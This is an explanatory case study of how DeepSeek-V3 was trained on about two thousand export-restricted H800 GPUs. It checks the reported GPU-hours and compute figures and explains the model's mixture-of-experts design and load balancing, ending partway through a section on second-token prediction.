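# DeepSeek-V3: training a near-frontier model on about two thousand H800 GPUs

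## The model, the chip and the terms needed to follow the case

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, processors that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips than its flagship had.

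The case is interesting because that cluster is small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own staff on the project's hardware, puts the clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and xAI at tens or even hundreds of thousands of processors. If about two thousand are enough to train a near-frontier model, meaning one close in measured ability to the best of its day, then such training may fit into a building that draws a few megawatts of electricity. DeepSeek has published neither a measurement of the power it used nor a total budget, so figures for either come from calculation or outside estimates.

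### What a training run is

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are the pieces into which software cuts text, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and V3 has 671 billion of them. During training, the software feeds in a batch of text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next. It then computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this process with new batches for weeks.

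Nearly all of the computation goes into pre-training, a pass through a huge body of general text. For V3, this text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then extended the amount of text the model can take in at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. The last stage, post-training, consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is adjusted according to their scores. Together, these stages make up the final run, the training that produced the released model. The 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported cover only the final run, not earlier experiments.

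A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Researchers count the arithmetic in a training run in FLOP, and chip makers state a processor's speed in FLOP per second. A GPU-hour is one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip most developers use for AI training) in use for one hour, so 2,048 GPUs running for a day use 49,152 GPU-hours. Developers pay for GPU-hours, but the amount of arithmetic done in each one depends on utilisation, which is the useful FLOP per second divided by the chips' rated peak. No cluster runs at that peak. An H800's peak speed is about twice as high on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) as on 16-bit ones (BF16), so the same run has about half the utilisation when measured against the FP8 peak instead of the BF16 peak.

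For the amount of arithmetic there is a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Of the rule's six FLOP per active parameter per token, two come from passing the token through the model, where each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to the parameter adjustments takes about twice as much computation, which adds the other four. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in a dense model is all of them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts), so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 14.8 trillion tokens.

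Zhao and colleagues published their own counts per token, for texts of 4,096 tokens, which allow a check on the rule.

| Model | Active parameters | Rule of thumb, billion FLOP per token (calculated) | Count by Zhao and colleagues, billion FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 | 394 |
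| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 |

The rule's estimate is 11 per cent too low for V3 and 19 per cent too low for its predecessor, V2. Part of the reason is probably that the rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. But it cannot explain why the rule's estimate is a tenth too high for Qwen. The published count gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training. The rule is close enough to this for comparing models whose training compute differs several times over.

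### From a hedge fund's cluster to DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the fund bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. High-Flyer funded the new company itself. Outside investors had little interest in an AI laboratory without a business model.

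DeepSeek's engineers later described the A100 cluster, which they had designed to be cheap, in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). Each server held eight A100s of the plainer type that plugs into a standard slot, and had one network card, where Nvidia's DGX-A100 server had nine. On matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI training, a GPU in this set-up ran at about 83 per cent of the speed of one in Nvidia's server, at 60 per cent of the price. The network used 122 switches, against 1,320 for a comparable cluster of Nvidia's design. The engineers estimated that their whole cluster cost about half as much as the Nvidia equivalent.

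Saving money this way made communication between GPUs slow, and the team wrote its own software to compensate. In 2021 the slow communication mattered little, because most models were small enough to need little traffic between GPUs. When large language models arrived, the team added NVLink bridges, Nvidia's fast direct connections, between pairs of cards. So DeepSeek's engineers had chosen weakly connected GPUs to save money, and had practice getting good results from them, before export rules gave them another reason to work this way.

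### How the H800 came about

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on exports of advanced chips to China. Under entry 3A090, BIS (2022) required a licence only for chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions and all inputs and outputs except those to memory. The second was a processing speed of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the bit length of an operation by the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

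Nvidia's flagship, the H100, has a rated peak of nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That puts it close to 16,000 on the BIS scale, more than three times the threshold, so Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's speed by about 70 per cent to get below it. Slowing the links reduced performance far less. Nvidia also had a reason to hurry, because in August 2022 it had disclosed that an earlier US restriction put an expected $400 million of quarterly sales in China at risk (Fortune, 2023).

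Nvidia first did this with the A800, a version of the A100. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had done the same with the H100 to make the H800, and that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the new chip, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Reuters saw a specification sheet that listed the H800's chip-to-chip speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100 (Taipei Times, 2023). Zhao and colleagues confirm the H800 figure for NVLink. BIS had counted all of a chip's outside connections together, so the H800's ordinary link to the rest of its server also had to fit within the 600 GB/s limit, which may be why Nvidia went as low as 400.

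Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations depend on that precision, but language model training hardly uses it. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 for AI work.

BIS closed the route a year later. It had learned that chips below its thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the communication test (BIS, 2023). A data-centre chip now fell under the strictest controls if its total processing performance, essentially the old product of bit length and speed, was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, according to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. BIS added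 the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips.

The 4,800 limit alone was enough to cover the H800, which matched the H100's speed and so scored more than three times the limit. BIS (2023) said in its press release that the new rule would take effect on 16 November 2023, about eight months after Nvidia had confirmed the chip. CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back, at least for a while, on stocks they had already imported and on less advanced chips.

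### Why slow links matter

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H800s, and training also requires a good deal of other data for each parameter. Developers therefore have to split a model of this size across many GPUs, which then depend on one another's results.

An and colleagues describe the usual ways of dividing the work among GPUs, which place quite different loads on the links between them. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and must combine their adjustments at every step. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. The later GPUs are idle until those results reach them. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer, so the GPUs must exchange partial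 results repeatedly within each pass. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training V3 because it was inefficient with the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.

A mixture-of-experts model requires extra communication because its experts sit on different GPUs. Each GPU has to send its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and then collect the results. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange.

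In V3's cluster, data travelled over NVLink within a server and over InfiniBand, a slower network, between servers. NVLink's 400 GB/s is the sum of both directions, so a GPU could send at 200 GB/s, or about 160 GB/s in practice. Each GPU also had its own InfiniBand card, which ran at 400 gigabits per second. That equals 50 GB/s, though Zhao and colleagues assume 40 GB/s. DeepSeek put eight of these cards in every server to make up for some of the missing NVLink capacity, but a token bound for another server still crossed a link with a quarter of NVLink's speed.

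How much a slower link slows training depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for it. Suppose that on H100s a fifth of each training step goes to NVLink transfers, while no computing happens. At 400 GB/s instead of 900, those transfers take 2.25 times as long, and the whole step takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25 times as long. The developer then needs a quarter more GPU-hours to train the same model. Naveen Rao, head of the start-up MosaicML, told Reuters in 2023, in the report carried by the Taipei Times, that he expected a slowdown of 10 to 30 per cent. By the same arithmetic, that range corresponds to H100s spending 8 to 24 per cent of each step waiting for NVLink.

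Rao did not think the handicap would last. "There are ways to get around all this algorithmically," he said. The calculation above is for a GPU that does nothing while its data is in transit. If the GPU can do other work in the meantime, the penalty shrinks, and with enough work it nearly disappears. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training to keep the GPUs working during transfers.

DeepSeek could do less about the number of chips. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs. They attribute the much smaller cluster that DeepSeek deployed, just over two thousand GPUs, to policy and regulation.

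### Dates

DeepSeek (2026) keeps a public list of its releases, which supplies the exact days below.

- **May 2024:** DeepSeek releases V2, with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active. V3 takes over its basic architecture.
- **26 December 2024:** DeepSeek releases V3.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, a model on the basis of V3 that reasons at length in writing before it answers. An R1-series model already existed inside the company when V3 was in training, and DeepSeek used it in V3's post-training.
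- **May 2025:** The hardware paper by Zhao and colleagues appears.
- **September 2025:** The journal *Nature* publishes a paper on R1.
- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek releases a preview of V4, and on 13 August the general version of the larger model, V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and its pre-training took in 33 trillion tokens. It keeps V3's mixture-of-experts framework with minor adjustments.

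## The reported GPU-hours and whether they add up

DeepSeek's technical report divides the final run into three stages and gives the GPU-hours for each. The last column converts them into days on the full cluster.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours (reported) | Cost at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour (reported) | Days on 2,048 GPUs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54.2 |
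| Extending the context to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 56.7 |

DeepSeek assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, so the dollar figures are double the GPU-hours and, like them, cover only the final run. Pre-training accounts for 96 per cent of the hours and is the stage that outsiders can check best.

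For pre-training, the GPU-hours should equal the 14.8 trillion tokens divided by the number one GPU processes in an hour. This holds only if the cluster processed each batch once, which does not always happen in large runs. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps and does not come back down. The developers then return to a saved copy of the model and repeat the work since that point, which uses GPU-hours without adding to the token count. DeepSeek reported that V3's training had no such jumps and that it never rolled the model back.

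### Rebuilding the total from one training step

For most of V3's pre-training, the batch in each training step held 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Zhao and colleagues later timed V3's training on 2,048 H800s at 19.926 seconds per step. The rest is arithmetic:

- 15,360 × 4,096 = 62.9 million tokens per step
- 62.9 million tokens ÷ 19.926 seconds = 3.16 million tokens per second, or 272.8 billion per day
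- 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 272.8 billion per day = 54.25 days
- 54.25 days × 49,152 GPU-hours per day = 2.667 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek's figure is 2.664 million GPU-hours, a difference of about 0.1 per cent. The match is probably this close because DeepSeek multiplied a rounded rate by the token count instead of adding up the hours for which the run occupied the cluster. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2,664,000.

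If so, the true total is somewhat higher. A figure calculated this way leaves out the time GPUs stood idle after a crash and any work the crash destroyed. It also ignores the slower start to training. DeepSeek raised the batch size gradually from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens, and the cluster is less efficient on small batches. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of the step time, the slow start should add only about 1 per cent. Crashes are harder to estimate, but they can have added a week at most, or about 12 per cent, because DeepSeek says that pre-training took less than two months (about 61 days) and the computation alone needs 54 days.

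The step time comes from a later test by DeepSeek, which also published the table, and not from the log of the original run. Zhao and colleagues were comparing two network layouts for the cluster, and the other layout took 19.946 seconds per step. Their timings show that DeepSeek's published numbers are consistent with one another. Evidence that the speed is real has to come from how much arithmetic it implies and from what others have achieved on similar chips.

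### Three counts of the arithmetic

There are three reasonable ways to count the FLOP in V3's pre-training, and the highest count is about a quarter above the lowest. The rule of thumb gives the lowest, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other two also include attention, but different amounts of it.

Attention can be represented as a square grid with a row and a column for each of the 4,096 tokens in a sequence, where each cell relates one token to another. V3 predicts text from left to right, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The cells above the diagonal, nearly half the grid, go unused, and efficient software skips them. The 250 billion FLOP per token that Zhao and colleagues published, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all of pre-training, covers only the lower triangle. Some developers count the entire square, following a convention from Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large models.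 This gives about 280 billion FLOP per token and 4.1 × 10²⁴ in total for V3.

The two counts differ by the upper triangle, which accounts for about 30 billion FLOP per token, and the lower triangle is practically the same size. Subtracting the lower triangle from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, within about 1 per cent of the rule of thumb's 222 billion, so attention explains nearly all of the rule's shortfall for V3. The middle count, 250 billion, is the best of the three for most purposes because it includes the attention arithmetic that the model needs and leaves out the half that it does not.

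| What the count includes | Billion FLOP per token | FLOP in pre-training | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, no attention | 222 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 342 | 35% | 17% |
| Attention, lower triangle only | 250 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Attention, whole square | 280 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues reported the 250 billion operations per token, the speeds of 385 and 432 trillion operations per second, and the corresponding BF16 percentages. The other figures are calculated.

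The split between attention and everything else also allows a rough check on the second stage in DeepSeek's table, which extended the context in 2,000 steps. The first thousand steps each used 1,920 sequences of 32,000 tokens, and the second thousand each used 480 sequences of 128,000, so every step held about 63 million tokens. The stage therefore processed about 126 billion tokens in 119,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as many GPU-hours per token as in pre-training. Part of the increase comes from attention. If attention's arithmetic per token grows in proportion to sequence length, the total arithmetic per token averages 3.3 times the pre-training level. The GPUs would then have run at a little under two-thirds of their pre-training speed, which is plausible for a stage that lasted two and a half days. The stage adds about 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent, to the pre-training total.

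The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training are harder to judge. At pre-training speed they would be enough for 28 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, going through them twice, so fine-tuning alone would have used all the hours if the examples averaged about 9,000 tokens. The hours also had to cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers one token at a time, which is slower than processing existing text in bulk. DeepSeek's table does not give separate figures for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if the true post-training figure were ten times higher, the total would rise by less than 2 per cent.

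### Two peaks, two percentages

The last two columns of the table above describe the same run, measured against different peaks. Readers can easily mistake which peak a writer means, partly because of how Nvidia states them.

Nvidia's product page for the H100, which has the same computing speed as the H800, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed by skipping zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant peaks are half as high, at 989 trillion for BF16 and 1,979 trillion for FP8. Zhao and colleagues' percentages imply the same BF16 peak, since they report 432 trillion FLOP per second as 43.7 per cent of peak.

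The 432 trillion figure is only about 22 per cent of the FP8 peak. Neither percentage is quite right for V3, because its training mixed the two formats. Most of the large matrix multiplications ran in FP8, while attention and some other parts stayed in BF16. The actual maximum was therefore between the two peaks, closer to the FP8 one.

An early outside estimate shows how much the choice of peak matters. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *artemium's shortform* started from 2.8 million GPU-hours and an FP8 peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assumed that DeepSeek had reached 40 per cent of that peak. This gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 50 per cent more than the 3.7 × 10²⁴ implied by DeepSeek's own count. Forty per cent is close to the share of the BF16 peak that DeepSeek reached, but about twice its share of the FP8 peak.

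### Epoch AI's reconstruction

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people suspected that the company had understated its training costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI computing, tested this by calculating the utilisation that the reported run implied. It used the rule of thumb to estimate the amount of arithmetic, and assumed 55 days of training on 2,048 H800s, each capable of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in FP8. This gave a utilisation of about 23 per cent.

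That chip speed belongs to the PCIe version of the H800, a card that plugs into a standard slot. Zhao and colleagues have since stated that DeepSeek uses the SXM version, a faster module that sits directly on the server's main GPU board. With the right chip, the sum becomes:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2,048 GPUs × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 55 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 17 per cent

Epoch AI's 23 per cent is close to the 22 per cent in the table above only because two differences nearly cancel out. Epoch left out attention, which lowers the result, and assumed a slower chip, which raises it.

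The correction strengthens Epoch AI's case. If DeepSeek understated its GPU-hours, then either the chips did less per hour than its figures imply or the run involved more arithmetic. The figures already imply fairly modest performance, at 17 per cent of the FP8 peak. Epoch AI concluded that the reported figures were "if anything high" for a model of this design, and that the real puzzle was why the run had taken so many GPU-hours.

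Epoch AI's answer was communication. It estimated that sending each token to eight experts, in each of the 58 layers that have experts, would generate about 10²⁰ bytes of traffic over 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of it had crossed InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per GPU, the transfers would have taken more than 11 days. That covers only sending the tokens out in the forward pass. The GPUs also have to collect the results, then repeat the whole exchange in the backward pass. Epoch estimated that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run. The reported total is believable only if DeepSeek kept much of this traffic off InfiniBand or moved it while the GPUs were computing, and DeepSeek says it did both.

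Much of the doubt about the reported GPU-hours at the time came from how well V3 performed. Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, took about twice as much computation to train and did considerably worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, since Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's architectural improvements, and thinks better data may have helped too. This explanation is reasonable, although Epoch had no way to measure how much each contributed. V3's strong benchmark scores are weak evidence of hidden GPU-hours, because its design is public and differs so much from Llama 3 70B's.

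### Nvidia's benchmark of the same model

Nvidia engineers have since tested how fast they could train V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,412 tokens per second per GPU on 1,024 H100s, using FP8 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's step time implies 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. At Nvidia's speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.91 million GPU-hours, 9 per cent more than DeepSeek reported.

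Tokens per second are the safest basis for this comparison. Nvidia's figures imply 261 billion FLOP per token, which matches neither of the counts by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because Nvidia includes an extra module that V3 uses in training to predict a second token ahead. Comparing FLOP per second would therefore reflect how the two companies count operations as well as how fast they train.

DeepSeek got slightly more out of the H800, which has slower links, than Nvidia did out of the H100. This is plausible because Nvidia's engineers describe their results as a snapshot of software still under development, with settings that may not be the best possible, and their software has to serve many different models. DeepSeek had only one model and one cluster to tune for, and could save weeks of GPU time by doing it well.

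The benchmark is an imperfect check on DeepSeek. It measured speed without producing a finished model. The software also sent every expert the same number of tokens, whereas in real training some experts receive more than others and the other GPUs have to wait for theirs to finish. Nvidia's engineers used DeepSeek's published code for the all-to-all exchange, so their result is not independent of DeepSeek's methods. The benchmark is still the best outside evidence that the reported speed is achievable, because someone other than DeepSeek took the measurements.

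It also suggests that low utilisation results from the model's design. The H100s averaged 368 trillion FLOP per second, or 19 per cent of their FP8 peak. That peak is rated for matrix multiplication, which took up less than half of V3's running time in Nvidia's measurements, compared with about 70 per cent for the dense Llama 3 405B. The rest of V3's time went on work such as sorting tokens by expert, which adds little to the FLOP count.

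### How far off the figures could be

Checks of this kind would expose a physically impossible claim. Even at their full FP8 peak, with no time lost, H800s would need about 520,000 GPU-hours for 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a reported total of 400,000 could not have been true. DeepSeek reported five times the minimum, which is physically possible.

For a less drastic understatement, DeepSeek would have to have misstated one of the quantities behind the total. The model's size is unlikely to be the one, because DeepSeek published V3's weights and anyone can count them. Epoch AI did a version of this from the model's configuration file. It multiplied 58 layers by 256 experts, three matrices per expert and the dimensions of each matrix (2,048 by 7,168), which gives about 653 billion parameters. The experts alone therefore make up nearly all of the 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek states.

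The GPUs are also unlikely to have run much slower than the reported figures imply. If pre-training had taken twice the reported GPU-hours for the same text, the H800s would have run at little more than half the speed of Nvidia's H100s. That could happen in a badly managed run, but it would be strange for a team whose published communication code Nvidia uses.

The token count is much harder to verify. DeepSeek has not released the training text, and outsiders cannot tell from the finished weights exactly how much of it the model saw. Twice as many tokens would have meant twice as many GPU-hours. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion reasonable and in line with other models of this scale, but this does not confirm the figure.

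The evidence for the size of the cluster also comes mainly from DeepSeek. The same 2.664 million GPU-hours could come from 2,048 GPUs in 54 days or from 4,096 in 27, and the larger cluster would draw about twice as much power. Zhao and colleagues, who are themselves DeepSeek employees, support the smaller number, since they report timings for 2,048 GPUs and describe a network with just over two thousand GPUs attached.

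These calculations cannot rule out earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek tested each technique on small models, did minimal tuning at large scale and then combined everything in a single full training run. If DeepSeek had instead abandoned a full-scale run after a month and started again, the abandoned run would have used about 1.5 million GPU-hours without changing the step time, token count or GPU-hours of the successful run.

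## How mixture-of-experts cut the arithmetic

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Using all of them would have taken about 18 times as much arithmetic in pre-training. At the speed DeepSeek reported, its 2,048 GPUs would have needed about 980 days instead of 54. A dense model of the same quality would probably need far fewer than 671 billion parameters, though, so V3's saving over such a model is probably less than 18-fold.

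### One token in one layer

Each of V3's 61 layers applies attention, then a feed-forward network, a block of matrix multiplications that processes each token on its own. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward network. In the other 58, DeepSeek replaced it with 257 smaller networks called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. Each token also passes through eight of the other 256, the routed experts.

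When a token reaches the experts, it is a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component called the router compares this list with a list of the same length for each routed expert, which the model learns during training. In simplified notation, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these steps:

| Formula | What it does |
|---|---|
| sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ) | Scores routed expert i. The token's list is u and the expert's list is eᵢ. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. |
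| T = the 8 experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ | Selects the experts. The small correction bᵢ depends on how busy expert i has been. |
| gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ Σ sⱼ, summed over the experts j in T | Gives each selected expert a weight gᵢ. The eight weights add up to 1. |
| h = u + S(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u), summed over the experts i in T | Produces the token's new list, h. S(u) is the output of the shared expert and Fᵢ(u) is the output of routed expert i. |

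DeepSeek had introduced this mix of small routed experts and shared ones in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). That paper's 16-billion-parameter model had two shared experts and 64 routed experts per layer, and each token used six of the routed ones. Older designs had fewer, larger experts. In the models DeepSeek built for comparison, which followed Google's earlier GShard design, each token used two experts out of 16. Choosing two from 16 allows 120 combinations, while V3's choice of eight from 256 allows about 400 trillion, so V3 can in principle tailor the parameters it uses much more closely to each token.

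### Where the parameters are

Epoch AI's multiplication, worked out exactly, gives 653.9 billion parameters for the routed experts, or 44 million each. In *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, Zhang and Su (2025), two engineers at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, counted the parameters in the other components. From these figures we can calculate how many parameters of each kind a token uses.

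| Component | Stored, billion | Used per token, billion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 671 | 37 |

The routed experts hold 97 per cent of the stored parameters but only 56 per cent of the parameters active for each token. Attention holds under 2 per cent of the stored parameters but nearly a third of the active ones.

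The ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers are 18,432 numbers wide, nine times the width of an expert. In the later layers, each token uses nine experts, so it takes almost the same feed-forward arithmetic per layer as in the first three. But each layer with experts has about 29 times as many feed-forward parameters in which to store what the model learns.

### How much arithmetic the design saves

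The table lists Zhao and colleagues' counts of FLOP per token alongside DeepSeek's own test results for the same models before post-training. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and MATH consists of competition math problems. The last column shows how badly each model predicts text from the Pile, a large text collection, so lower is better.

| Model | Billion FLOP per token | Relative to V3 | MMLU-Pro | MATH | Pile, bits per byte |
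|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 | 1 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (dense) | 394 | 1.6 | 58.3 | 54.4 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 2,448 | 9.8 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 0.542 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models can match dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. That is true of V3 compared with Llama, but V3 used only 37 per cent less arithmetic per token than Qwen. Llama also predicts text from the Pile slightly better than V3. Because the three companies trained on different text, we can't tell from this comparison how much of V3's advantage comes from its mixture-of-experts design.

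In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text. The study covered over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as the computation a dense model needs to reach a given prediction error, divided by what a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same error. Leverage rose as the share of experts in use fell and as the training budget grew.

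To check their formula, Tian and colleagues trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, which used 3.1 per cent of its experts for each token. It did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, trained on the same trillion tokens with over seven times the computation. V3 uses nine of 257 experts, or 3.5 per cent. If its leverage were also seven, a dense model would need about 260 billion parameters to match it. This is a rough guess, because V3's pre-training took several hundred times as much computation as the test. V3's leverage should be higher than seven if it follows the trend they found.

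*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of more than 2,000 training runs, also found large benefits from adding experts. With the arithmetic per token held fixed, extra experts kept improving the models, even when a layer had 128 times as many expert parameters as a token used. V3's ratio is about 29, so DeepSeek had room to go further, and it has since done so with V4-Pro, which uses about 3 per cent of its parameters per token, compared with 5.5 per cent for V3.

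Li and colleagues found that shared experts left performance about the same or made it slightly worse. Their largest model had 6.6 billion parameters, a hundredth of V3's size, so the shared expert may still help V3.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

Less arithmetic means fewer GPU-hours only if tokens spread evenly over the experts, because GPUs that finish early have to wait for the busiest one. If each GPU held one expert and the busiest expert received 72 per cent more tokens than the average, the average GPU would work for only 58 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.72). In V3's training, the 256 routed experts of a layer were spread over 64 GPUs, four to each, so some of the unevenness cancelled out.

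Uneven loads also tend to get worse without intervention. Experts that receive many tokens early in training improve faster, so the router sends them even more. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely used experts get too little training signal to improve. Their parameters therefore take up memory for little benefit.

The usual remedy is a penalty term, which developers add to the prediction error that training minimises:

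penalty = α × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all routed experts

Here fᵢ is expert i's share of the tokens, scaled so that an even load gives 1. Pᵢ is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Raising α makes the loads more even but pulls the parameters further from the values that predict text best.

V3 relies mainly on the correction bᵢ instead. It starts at zero for every expert. After each training step, the software counts the tokens each expert received, then lowers bᵢ by 0.001 for experts with more than the average and raises it by 0.001 for experts with less. Suppose a token's eighth- and ninth-best experts score 0.62 and 0.60, and the ninth-best has a correction of zero. If the eighth-best has been overloaded for 30 more steps than it has been underloaded, its corrected score is 0.59, so the token goes to the ninth-best. The correction affects only this choice, and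 the weight of the expert's output still depends on the original score. DeepSeek froze the corrections for the last 500 billion tokens.

DeepSeek researchers had published the method four months before V3, in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). They compared it with a penalty of medium strength (α = 0.001). Perplexity in the table below measures prediction error, so lower is better.

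| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, penalty → correction | Excess load on busiest expert, penalty → correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 9.56 → 9.50 | 72% → 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 200 billion | 7.97 → 7.92 | 52% → 4% |

Perplexity fell by less than 1 per cent, so the main gain was in load balance. The excess loads are averaged over the model's layers and measured on a whole test set. Loads in a single training batch are less even.

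Wang and colleagues also tried a step size of 0.0001, which took too long to even out the loads, and one of 0.01, which made the corrections fluctuate late in training. Making the corrections larger for more overloaded experts improved the balance slightly but not the predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of routing, DeepSeek's updates steadily reduce a function that combines the routing scores with the imbalance. The proof assumes that no expert switches between having too many tokens and too few.

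The software has to use counts from earlier text, because a correction based on the current text could reveal something about tokens the model is supposed to predict. A rival method, expert choice, has this flaw because each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, which balances the loads perfectly but makes the choice for one token depend on later ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token.

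### Predicting a second token

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position, whereas most language models learn to predict only the next one. During training, an extra module predicted the second token by combining the main model's result for the current position with the actual next token and passing them through one more layer. DeepSeek added the module's error to the total that training minimised, with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

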